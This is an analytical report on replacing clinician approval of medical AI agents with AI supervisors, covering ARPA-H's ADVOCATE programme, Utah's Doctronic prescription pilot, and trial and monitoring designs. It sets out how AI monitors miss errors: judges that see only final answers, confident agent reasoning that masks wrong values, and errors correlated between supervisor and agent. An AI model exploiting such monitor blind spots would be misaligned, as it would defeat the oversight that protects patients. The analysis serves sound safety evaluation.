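The US government is funding an attempt to replace clinicians' approval with AI supervision through ADVOCATE, a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). Its patient-facing agents would help people manage heart failure between appointments, for example by giving dietary advice, changing prescriptions and deciding when to involve a human. The call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), states that a supervisory agent should end the need for clinicians to approve outputs before they take effect.

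The supervisor would read the patient's messages and the clinical agent's responses. It would assess their accuracy, the urgency of the case, the uncertainty, and the risks of acting or not acting. It would then let the agent's action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor could stop the agent and switch it to a safe mode.

ARPA-H chose three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, to build the patient-facing agents, and Stanford University to build the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in health systems. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is the independent evaluator. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year.

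Stanford's supervisor has three stages, each using more computation than the last: an outlier filter, a rule-based screen, and an auditing agent that investigates in depth and gives reasons for its verdict on each claim. Its performance will depend on how the stages are combined. Suppose each stage independently catches 95% of harmful decisions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If only flagged decisions go on to the next stage, a harmful decision has to trigger all three, and the supervisor catches 0.95³, or 86%, of them. If any stage can raise an alarm alone, the supervisor catches nearly all harmful decisions but also flags 14% of harmless ones. The outlier filter might also miss errors that look ordinary, such as mistakenly sending a man home with a stomach bug diagnosis, because that is one of the most common decisions an emergency department makes.

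The call for proposals does set numerical targets, which rise between the programme's first two phases:

| Measure | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor: judging the clinical agent's accuracy | >85% | >95% |
| Supervisor: judging uncertainty | >85% | >95% |
| Supervisor: judging urgency and the risk of an intervention | >90% | >97% |
| Supervisor: judging whether tasks go to the right staff | >90% | >97% |
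| Supervisor: response time | <3 seconds | <1 second |
| Clinical agent: appropriate triage | >85% | >95% |
| Clinical agent: serious errors | <5% | <3% |

The main weakness is that the supervisor has no separate targets for missed errors and false alarms. Suppose the clinical agent makes serious errors in 3% of its decisions, the maximum allowed. A supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time. If the first target means the share of correct verdicts, that supervisor would meet it without catching a single serious error. The Johns Hopkins evaluators could avoid this by reporting the rates of missed errors and false alarms separately.

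The agents will be evaluated twice before they enter larger studies with patients. The evaluation at month 9 will use synthetic patients. At month 21, people will use the agents, and the evaluation will compare the clinical agents with cardiologists. Until then, these are targets for systems still in development.

### How many alarms are real

A supervisor that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful decisions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless decisions that it lets through. Suppose that both are 95%, and that 1% of 10,000 decisions are harmful:

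- Of the 100 harmful decisions, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 harmless decisions, it wrongly flags 5%, or 495.

That makes 590 alarms, of which 95 (16%) are real. The share depends on how common harmful decisions are and on the specificity:

| Harmful decisions | Specificity | Alarms | Real alarms | Share real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 95% | 770 | 285 | 37% |
| 1% | 95% | 590 | 95 | 16% |
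| 1% | 99% | 194 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 509 | 9 or 10 | 2% |

As the clinical agent improves, a larger share of the supervisor's alarms is therefore false. If harmful decisions fall from 1% to 0.1%, clinicians still get about 500 alarms but have to review more than 50 to find a real one.

The supervisor is still useful because it reduces the number of cases clinicians need to review. If clinicians catch 60% of the harmful decisions they look at, reviewing all 10,000 decisions would stop 60 of the 100 harmful ones. Reviewing only the 590 alarms would stop 57, with about a seventeenth of the reading. This benefit depends on clinicians continuing to take alarms seriously. If five false alarms for every real one lead them to dismiss most alarms, and their catch rate drops to 30%, they would stop only about 28 harmful decisions.

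False alarms can also harm patients directly. If the supervisor blocks the man's CT angiogram because of his kidneys, he waits for a scan that the clinical agent had rightly ordered. An evaluator should record how long each wrongful block delays an action, particularly in emergencies.

### What published tests have found

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested layers of checks on six AI agents in a simulated radiology department. The agents recorded whether someone had communicated a finding, prepared material for tumor boards and updated follow-up recommendations. In 43 of the 91 test cases, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as an outside letter that named the wrong side of the body. Every agent worked through every case with three levels of protection, which made 1,638 runs:

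| Protection | Runs with a high-severity error |
| --- | --- |
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, fixed rules and an AI checker | 13.2% |

The rules and the checker together removed just under a third of the high-severity errors (a drop of 6.2 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). That is useful but far from enough to replace a clinician. Between 64% and 68% of the blocked actions wouldn't have caused a violation, and that share could be higher in ordinary use, where misleading documents are presumably rarer. The blocks didn't detectably reduce task success, probably because the system returned blocked actions to the agent for revision instead of sending them to a person.

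A checker's performance also depends on what it can see. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs from MedAgentBench, the simulated record system, and planted one error in each copy, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test. Six AI judges then assessed the 416 faulty runs and the correct originals separately. The last column covers errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged, and gives how much more often the judges flagged the faulty run than its original:

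| What the judge saw | Correct runs flagged | Extra flags for faulty runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task and the final answer | 56% | −1 point |
| The agent's tool calls as well | 44% | 49 points |
| The record's responses and the agent's reasoning as well | 8% | 80 points |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and couldn't tell them from the faulty ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that human supervisors can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. A supervisor should therefore see the source data.

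Adding the agent's own reasoning didn't improve the judges' performance overall. It reduced their detection of misreported clinical values by 18 percentage points, possibly because a confident account makes a wrong number more believable.

Ghafouri's other results suggest that a model tuned for medicine is not necessarily a better supervisor. MedGemma, which is tuned this way, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. AI judges combined with a rule-based checker that had access to the full record detected 97% of the planted errors. The detection rate would probably be lower in real use, because the rules cover many of the things Ghafouri altered, including patient identity, doses and required blood tests. Only 12 of the planted errors were in the most dangerous category.

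*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design that imitates a hospital hierarchy. Up to three agents in the first tier assess a case, and each reports the case's risk, its own confidence and whether to escalate. A single vote can escalate the case to a second tier of up to two specialists, and from there to one senior agent, but the higher tier can refuse it. The second tier accepted 85.0% of escalations and the third accepted 70.1%. Every refusal is a possible missed escalation, so an evaluator should have clinicians review a sample of refusals.

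The tiered system outperformed other designs on four of five safety benchmarks. Removing the first tier's agents lowered the safety score more than removing any other tier's, and using the strongest models only in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. However, the benchmarks mostly test whether an AI refuses harmful requests, answers safety questions or follows a stated ethical priority. None of them tests whether the system can find a clinical agent's real mistakes. The system also took about 19 seconds per test item on average, while ADVOCATE will allow only one second.

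In a small study with six doctors and 20 triage scenarios, the system was right in 8 scenarios on its own and in 12 after the doctors' feedback. The feedback corrected four answers and made no right answers wrong, but this could be chance (P = 0.125 by an exact test). The doctors agreed moderately about whether human oversight had been necessary (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but not at all about whether the system had dealt with the safety risks (−0.10). Because doctors can disagree about the right answer, any count of missed escalations is also uncertain.

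The system also tended to ask for a human when its agents were more confident, mostly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. This is reasonable, because a system that escalates only uncertain cases will send the man home without human review if its diagnosing agent is 95% sure that he has a stomach bug.

### Shared blind spots

A supervisor that catches 95% of planted errors may catch far fewer of the errors that the clinical agents actually make. Suppose the agents make 100 harmful errors. Sixty are slips, such as a wrong unit, and the supervisor catches 95% of them, or 57. The other 40 come from misunderstandings that the supervisor's model shares, and it catches only 30% of them, or 12. The supervisor therefore misses 31 errors, while a hospital that had tested it only with planted slips would expect it to miss 5.

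Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

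Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this weakens a panel of AI judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, that is 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were each right in 91–93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that level, when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, instead of about 8% if their errors were independent.

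These tests used general questions and preferences, not clinical decisions. Some of the overlap could also come from wrong answer keys, since good judges would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled item. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models also made errors in the same places as a different kind of AI judge.

This matters for ADVOCATE, where ARPA-H requires the supervisor's developers to train it independently of the clinical agents, partly to prevent it from simply agreeing with them. But the programme excludes building foundation models (the large general models beneath such agents) from scratch, so the supervisor and the agents will all start from existing ones. Using separate teams is a good precaution, but the supervisor could still make the same errors as the agents.

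A weaker model can sometimes add more independent information than another strong one. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and smaller open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. However, the majority vote of a mixed panel was right in 91.5% of comparisons, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models, because the smaller models made more mistakes. Errors from fixed rules also differ from those of models, which is a good argument for the rule-based stage in Stanford's design.

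A supervisor that shares no training with the agents can still repeat their error if it reads the same misleading evidence. In the radiology simulation, the agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant runs, whether or not they made an error. They had usually seen the information and misjudged it, and the AI checker worked from the same sources. A supervisor, like a doctor doing a second review, also needs the original conversation with the patient, because the agents' notes may leave something out.

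To measure the supervisor's catch rate, an evaluator should collect the clinical agents' own errors from simulation and shadow mode. Clinicians should find these errors independently of the supervisor, because it would score 100% on a sample containing only errors that had set off alarms. As with retrospective auditors, the evaluator also has to check many unflagged decisions. She should repeat the test whenever the hospital replaces either model, because the overlap may change.

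### The case for and against AI supervision

After a supervisor catches an error, somebody still has to fix it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compares ways of responding to errors in clinical AI decisions. With no intervention, the AI had resolved 24% of its errors by the next checkpoint. In three sets of cases, rejecting the faulty step without further guidance resolved between 16% and 32%, which was hardly better than doing nothing. A structured correction resolved between 67% and 79%, but new potential harm followed in 28% to 33% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% after a rejection alone. The supervisor therefore has to check the revised decision too, and the evaluator should score the patient's care at the end of the case rather than count corrected errors.

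The best argument for AI supervision is scale. ARPA-H points out that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, so careful review by a specialist is not a realistic alternative for many patients. An AI supervisor can check every message at any hour without getting tired or rushing through a batch of orders. Measured catch rates for human reviewers range from about 20% to 75%, so an AI supervisor that stopped 69% of real errors would compare well with many of them.

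An AI supervisor's consistency can also be a disadvantage. Doctors overlook different things, so if one sends home a patient who has stopped taking his blood thinner, the next may ask about it. An AI supervisor that doesn't recognize the danger could miss it in every similar patient at every hospital that uses the same model, and no alarm would reveal the pattern.

On present evidence, AI supervisors are worth adding to clinician review, but they do not yet justify removing it from high-risk decisions. The radiology checks left most serious errors uncorrected, and the higher figures come mainly from planted errors. A hospital could reasonably start with easily reversed actions, such as repeat blood tests, if the supervisor has passed a test on the agents' real errors and staff can answer its alarms on a busy night.

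## Withdrawing human review in stages with real patients

A hospital that has tested its agents and their supervisor in simulation can withdraw clinician review in four stages. In the first, called shadow mode, the system runs on live cases without affecting care. In the second, a clinician approves each action before it takes effect. In the third, the system acts and a clinician reviews every case afterwards. In the fourth, clinicians review only a sample of cases. Each step exposes patients to more of the system's errors, so the hospital needs good evidence from one stage before it starts the next.

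### What each stage can show

In shadow mode, the doctors treating the 68-year-old man with abdominal pain don't see the agents' output, so an evaluator can compare it with their independent decisions and with his final diagnosis. This gives the cleanest estimate of the AI's error rate on the hospital's own patients. Shadow mode can't show the effects of the agents' orders, because nobody carries them out. The information-gathering agent is also hard to test this way. If it reads the doctors' notes, it benefits from their questions, and if it interviews the man itself, he has to answer everything twice while in severe pain.

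At A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, a human must approve the agents' actions before they are carried out. The agents now affect care, and the hospital can measure how many errors reviewers catch and how many they add. To decide whether to move to the next stage, the evaluator has to judge the AI's drafts rather than the versions that doctors approved. If doctors correct 30 dangerous drafts out of 1,000 and no patient comes to harm, the review is working, which is a reason to keep it.

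When review comes after action, the system has crossed the delegation boundary to A3. A clinician still examines every case, but she can prevent harm only if she does so before it occurs. A doctor who checks a prescription renewal the same afternoon may be able to cancel it before the patient takes a tablet. If the agents send a patient home with a blocked artery, a review the next morning is too late. This stage therefore suits actions that can be reviewed before they cause harm.

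Sampled review can show whether performance holds up over time, but it protects few individual patients. If a system handles 2,000 cases a month and makes a harmful error in one of every 1,000, a random 5% sample has only about a 10% chance of including either of the month's two errors. Adding high-risk cases to the random sample would improve the odds.

| Stage | Reasons to move on | Reasons to step back |
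| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow mode | Harmful outputs stay below a preset limit, including among emergencies | The agents miss an emergency that the doctors recognized |
| Approval before action | Unedited drafts stay below the limit, and staff answer escalations in time | Reviewers keep correcting the same dangerous error |
| Review after action | Harm is no more common than with prior approval | A patient suffers a serious preventable injury, or reviews come too late |
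| Sampled review | None, since sampling continues for as long as the system runs | Errors in the sample exceed a limit, or the model or its permissions change |

The hospital should set numerical thresholds for these conditions before it starts reducing review. It also has to keep enough reviewers available to return to full review at short notice.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The main real-world case is in Utah, where Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, mostly for chronic conditions. The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. Doctronic's proposal describes the product as "a multi-agent AI system" but doesn't explain how the agents divide the work, so the pilot provides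 little evidence about handoffs. The pilot is still relevant because it is intended to test delegated action, whether or not the product counts as multi-agent.

Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle of their current medicine. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

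The agreement withdraws review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

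Phase one is A2, and phases two and three are A3. The agreement has no shadow mode. For pre-launch evidence, the proposal cites a study in which Doctronic's AI and clinicians gave the same top diagnosis in 81% of 500 urgent-care consultations and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. Some of the researchers were Doctronic staff, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug.

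The agreement gives the threshold as 250 patients in total, whereas Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's summary from January, gives it as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office changed the rule. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

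The new rule is much better because the old one could have ended prior approval for blood thinners after a few hundred mostly harmless renewals. The list of about 190 drugs includes vitamin D and melatonin alongside the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. But the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, and Doctronic's co-founder says many users return almost immediately for a second or third renewal, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people.

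A larger weakness is that the agreement lists benchmarks, such as the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but not the values that would justify moving to the next stage. Utah's newer pilots, in which AI may diagnose and treat a few conditions, are stricter. According to the office, they need at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" (cases the system must refuse or escalate) across hundreds of cases before they can apply to have physicians review cases after the AI has acted. A severe adverse event pauses autonomous operation and restores full physician review.

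One of these pilots, Nolla Health's app for acne, began on 5 October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot requires human approval before the AI acts for the first 100 patients, weekly review after it acts for the next 400, and monthly checks of at least 10% from then on. The smaller numbers are reasonable for creams and gels, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

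### The first five months of results

In May 2026 the state published data from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. When that physician wanted more information instead, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Some accounts report the 91% figure and others the 97% figure, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that both come from the state's data sheet.

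The 91% figure is better for estimating what is lost without review, because the second look could only raise the score. The renewals that the first physician approved do not appear to have had a second look. If a second physician had objected to 9% of those as well, both would have approved only 83% of the AI's recommendations. The choice between 91% and 97% would decide whether the AI met a 95% requirement like the one in the newer pilots.

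Physicians also judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. If the too-cautious ones were cases in which the physician would have renewed, 1,000 requests would break down as follows:

| AI's decision | First physician would renew | First physician would not yet renew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
| Escalates | 87 | 193 |

The first physicians judged that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than a routine renewal, and the AI would have renewed 65 of them. Its missed-escalation rate was therefore 25%, despite 91% agreement overall. The rate falls to about 10% if only the requests that both physicians wanted to hold count as missed. An AI that renewed everything would have matched the first physicians in 742 cases, so Doctronic's system does distinguish between requests, but less well than one might infer from the 91% agreement rate.

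Most of the misses were probably not dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated every reported disagreement as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower and noted that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

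The ratings rest on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, which is a weakness, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. In *Healthcare AI*, slides for the licensing board, Utah officials added that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that an independent evaluation had begun. If reviewers differ that much among themselves, some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences of opinion, and a single reviewer's approval is an unreliable standard for safety.

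The company has said it can "tune the system" to escalate fewer cases. The state has said it is in no hurry for this, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If the company does make this change, the cases so far would come from an earlier version of the system. At the least, the evaluator should rerun them on the new version, and the count towards 250 should probably start again.

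### The request to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that a physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. It also cited the company's monthly reports and its own power to change or cancel the pilot.

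That is a good answer about phase one, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what comes later. If the pilot is safe because the physician is there, its safety can't justify removing her. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The criticism changed the pilot. The state removed two drugs from the list, flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and butalbital, a headache drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that patients on blood thinners answer questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each renewal, and that any positive answer go to a physician. These patients would also need a visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. The state has since formed a working group with the board,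 and FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state set up a network of independent evaluators in October.

Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months. A physician still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo. The blog post *Les agents IA arrivent en médecine* was therefore wrong to say that the agent had been renewing prescriptions by itself since January. A year after the agreement was signed, the best-known test of delegated prescribing has apparently produced no data on the practice. The agreement's twelve-month term also ended in October. Extension is not automatic, and it is unclear whether the state has granted one.

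### Why agreement can't replace outcomes

Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI missed something, they probably missed it too. The state's memorandum gives a realistic example, in which a doctor stops or changes a drug at a recent visit but the old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data. The AI recommends a renewal, the physician approves it, and the case counts as agreement even though the patient should no longer take the drug.

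Matching physicians is also a modest standard for this task. According to the memorandum, a covering clinician often approves ordinary renewals from a queue with little individual review. The office uses this to argue that the pilot shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than everyone else. That is partly fair, but an AI that matches a hurried clinician could repeat the same oversights across the whole state. The memorandum also acknowledges that missing information about recent changes matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot targets.

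The AI may be right even when a physician disagrees with it. For example, a physician might delay a renewal that the AI would have approved in order to wait for a blood test, and the patient may run out of a medicine he needs. The agreement rate doesn't measure whether the delay helped or harmed him. Finding out requires following his health for months.

The pilot is poorly placed to detect harm. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the original prescriber receives no alert about a renewal, although the renewal does appear in the Surescripts data. Doctronic has to report any adverse outcome of which it "becomes aware", but if a patient bleeds and goes to a hospital where staff don't know about the pilot, nobody may connect the bleed to the renewal. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that no patients were harmed.

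Some harms wouldn't look like incidents. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a critique in *JAMA Health Forum*, points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up. A patient who renews by phone for a year may miss the visit where a doctor would have noticed his rising blood pressure.

When the pilot started, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) to track adherence, safety, access and cost. The state later said it would add most outcome measures in later phases, once it had established safety. It is sensible to postpone measuring benefits, but safety outcomes need to be tracked from the first patient. An evaluator could contact every patient after 30 and 90 days, check hospital and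 pharmacy records with the patient's consent, and have physicians outside the company judge which injuries the renewal probably caused.

### How many harm-free cases are enough

Even perfect follow-up of a few hundred patients can't rule out a rare harm. If the true rate of serious harm is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a harm-free record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

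(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

| Cases without serious harm | Rate that is still possible |
| --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A harm rate of 1.2% would be alarming for a routine renewal. At a million renewals a year, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean serious harm to 100 patients. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases if no patient in the series is seriously harmed, and about 47,000 if one is.

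Doctronic's 250 cases are weaker evidence of the AI's safety than they appear in the table, because physicians stopped the renewals they considered unsafe. If no patient is harmed in phase one, that result sets an upper bound on the harm rate of the AI and the physician together. To estimate the rate for the AI alone, the evaluator has to count the recommendations that would have caused harm without intervention, and that count depends on the reviewers' judgement. Phase two, with 1,000 patients, will provide the first direct evidence about renewals that go out unreviewed.

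The cases also have to be similar enough to combine. If nine groups of medicines each complete 250 harm-free prescriptions, the total of 2,250 suggests a harm rate below 0.13%. The rate for blood thinners alone could still be as high as 1.2%, and harm-free vitamin D renewals don't lower that limit. Several prescriptions for one patient also don't count as independent cases.

Among 30,000 patients on blood thinners, some will have serious bleeds or strokes whether the AI or a clinician renews the prescription. The rule of three therefore works only for injuries that someone can confidently attribute to the AI. For other injuries, the hospital needs a comparison group.

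### The precedent of retinal screening

IDx-DR is a well-known example of a medical AI that went through a proper trial before it was used without a clinician's interpretation. It analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and indicates whether primary care staff should refer the patient to a specialist. In its main trial, published in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the AI's results with those of an independent reading centre, which used more detailed images. The AI detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Both figures exceeded the preset goals of 85% and 82.5%, and US regulators authorized the product that year.

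Utah's Doctronic agreement has neither the independent standard nor the pass marks of the IDx-DR trial. But IDx-DR had an easier job. It answers one question from one kind of image, a wrong referral leads to an unneeded visit to an eye specialist, and a patient it misses may well be caught at the next screening. The trial measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight. Accuracy at a single step would be much weaker evidence for a system that sends the man with abdominal pain home, because he may not get another chance to be diagnosed.

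### Comparing care with and without review

A hospital that withdraws review usually hopes to save time without making care worse, so the suitable design is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new arrangement is worse by more than a preset margin. The hospital withdraws review only if the whole confidence interval for the extra harm lies below that margin.

The margin is an ethical choice as much as a statistical one. In the invented example with 10,000 cases, about 109 patients were harmed with review and 200 without it. A margin of one percentage point would allow up to 100 more patients to be harmed, so removing review could be judged acceptable in a large enough trial even though it nearly doubled the harm. Patients and clinicians should help set the margin before anyone has seen results.

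A tighter margin takes many more patients. If the true harm rate is p in both groups and the margin is δ, each group needs about

15.7 × p(1 − p) / δ²

patients for an 80% chance of success, with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. At a harm rate of 1.1%, that is about 1,700 patients per group for a margin of one percentage point, 6,800 for half a point and 43,000 for a fifth of a point.

A poorly run non-inferiority trial can make an unsafe system look safe. If clinicians check cases in the unreviewed group, or if half of the injuries go unrecorded, the measured difference between the groups shrinks. The evaluator therefore has to monitor whether clinicians are checking those cases, and search for injuries equally hard in both groups.

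Randomizing individual patients often doesn't prevent one group's care from affecting the other's. Suppose half the patients in an emergency department get doctor-approved orders and half don't. The doctor has half as many orders to check, so she may check them more carefully than usual. All the patients also share a CT scanner, so if the unreviewed agents order too many scans, patients in the reviewed group wait longer too, and the comparison misses part of the harm. When agents share queues or staff, randomizing whole clinics is better.

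Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so each adds less information, much as AI judges with correlated errors do. The trial needs more patients by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 200 patients per clinic and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is about 3. The trial with a half-point margin then needs about 20,400 patients and 100 clinics in each group, instead of 6,800 patients. Few health systems are that large.

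As part of ADVOCATE, the federal programme for heart-failure agents, Kaiser Permanente plans shadow-mode deployments followed by pragmatic randomized trials, which test a treatment in ordinary care with few restrictions on who can take part. ARPA-H describes a deployment across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics. Duke University plans tests at five health systems and at rural sites, using two different record systems. Shadow mode followed by randomized trials is the most promising sequence now under way, but it is still at the planning stage. It is also unclear whether the trials will compare the agents with ordinary care or compare different levels of review.

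A trial of AI against ordinary care could find that patients do better with the AI, perhaps because it is available at night, without showing whether they would do better still if a doctor checked its decisions. To measure the effect of review, the hospital has to give every group the same AI and randomize the level of review. One group of clinics could keep requiring human approval before the AI acts, another could review every case within a day, and a third could review a 10% sample.

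Utah's agreement moves all patients in a group of medicines from phase one to phase two together, so a change in results might come from the loss of prior approval, a new version of the model or a different mix of patients. The state could instead randomly assign half of the next 1,000 patients to keep prior approval, which would require no new software. Both groups would then use the same software in the same months. Groups of 500 would be too small to reveal rare injuries, but they could show whether wrong renewals, missed blood tests or gaps in treatment become much more common when the physician reviews renewals only afterwards. Random assignment would also reduce the uncertainty about who chooses to use the service, which the office's memorandum identifies as an unknown bias, although the results might still not apply to people who avoid it.

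A hospital with few clinics could start them all with prior approval and withdraw it from one clinic at a time in random order, a design known as a stepped wedge. Each clinic then serves as its own comparison. Because later months have less review, the effect of a model update partway through the trial can be mistaken for an effect of withdrawing review. The developer would have to freeze the software for the length of the trial or release each update to all the clinics at once.

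### Stopping rules

Each of these trials needs stopping rules, written in advance and applied by a committee that doesn't work for the developer. If the AI probably caused a serious injury, prior approval should resume at once while the committee investigates, as in Utah's newer pilots. The Doctronic agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time for any reason, but it doesn't specify any event that would automatically restore prior approval by physicians.

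Less serious errors need a numerical limit. Suppose that the AI normally makes an error in 1% of cases, and that physicians review a random 200 of the 2,000 cases each month. The hospital returns to full review if the sample contains six or more errors. If the error rate stays at 1%, this will happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 3%, the chance of returning to full review is about 55% after the first month and about 80% within two months. In those two months, the system will make around 120 errors, so a hospital that can't accept that many has to sample more cases or check more often.

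Frequent checks make false results more likely. If two arrangements are equally safe and the committee tests for a difference ten times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of finding one at some point. The committee should still be able to restore physician review on fairly weak evidence of harm, since an unnecessary return to review takes time but probably harms few patients. It should withdraw review only after the planned number of patients has completed follow-up, because acting earlier on a chance run of good results could end review for everyone.

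## Monitoring after launch and the evidence regulators ask for

A trial that supports withdrawing human review covers one version of the system, with the patients and equipment the hospital had during the trial. Any of these can change a week later. A model company may update the diagnosing agent's model, the developer may reword a prompt, or the laboratory may buy a new analyser. The trial's result still holds for the setup it tested, but the hospital no longer uses that setup.

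### Which changes call for which tests

Suppose the laboratory starts reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. The result for the 68-year-old man with abdominal pain, which was 4 in the old unit, is now 36. A healthy patient's result might be 9, which would be alarming in the old unit, so an interpreting agent that overlooks the change could send many healthy people for scans.

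The hospital can convert 500 stored results to the new unit and run the interpreting agent on them. If the agent reports the same findings as before, the other agents don't need another test because they receive the same information. If the findings differ, the hospital should give the new findings to the diagnosing agent and check whether its orders change.

Other changes need a test of the whole system from the start:

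| Change | What to retest | What could go wrong for the man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The laboratory uses a new unit | The interpreting agent, and the system if its findings change | The agent misreads his lactate |
| The information-gathering agent has a shorter prompt | The agent, then the system | It still asks about his blood thinner, but the answer no longer reaches the diagnosing agent |
| An agent runs on a new model | The agent, then the system | The new model invents a result when one is missing |
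| The orchestrator has a new routing rule | The system | His lactate result waits until every other blood result is ready |
| The diagnosing agent may now cancel scans | The system, with a doctor approving each cancellation at first | It cancels his CT angiogram because of a false allergy entry |
| A nursing home opens nearby | The system, on recent local cases | He has dementia and can't say which drugs he takes |

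The last change involves no new software, so the developer would not know about it. The hospital can also be the last to hear about a new model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary from a consultancy that sells regulatory services, recommends that manufacturers negotiate with their suppliers for fixed model versions and advance notice of changes. Hospitals should ask for the same in their contracts.

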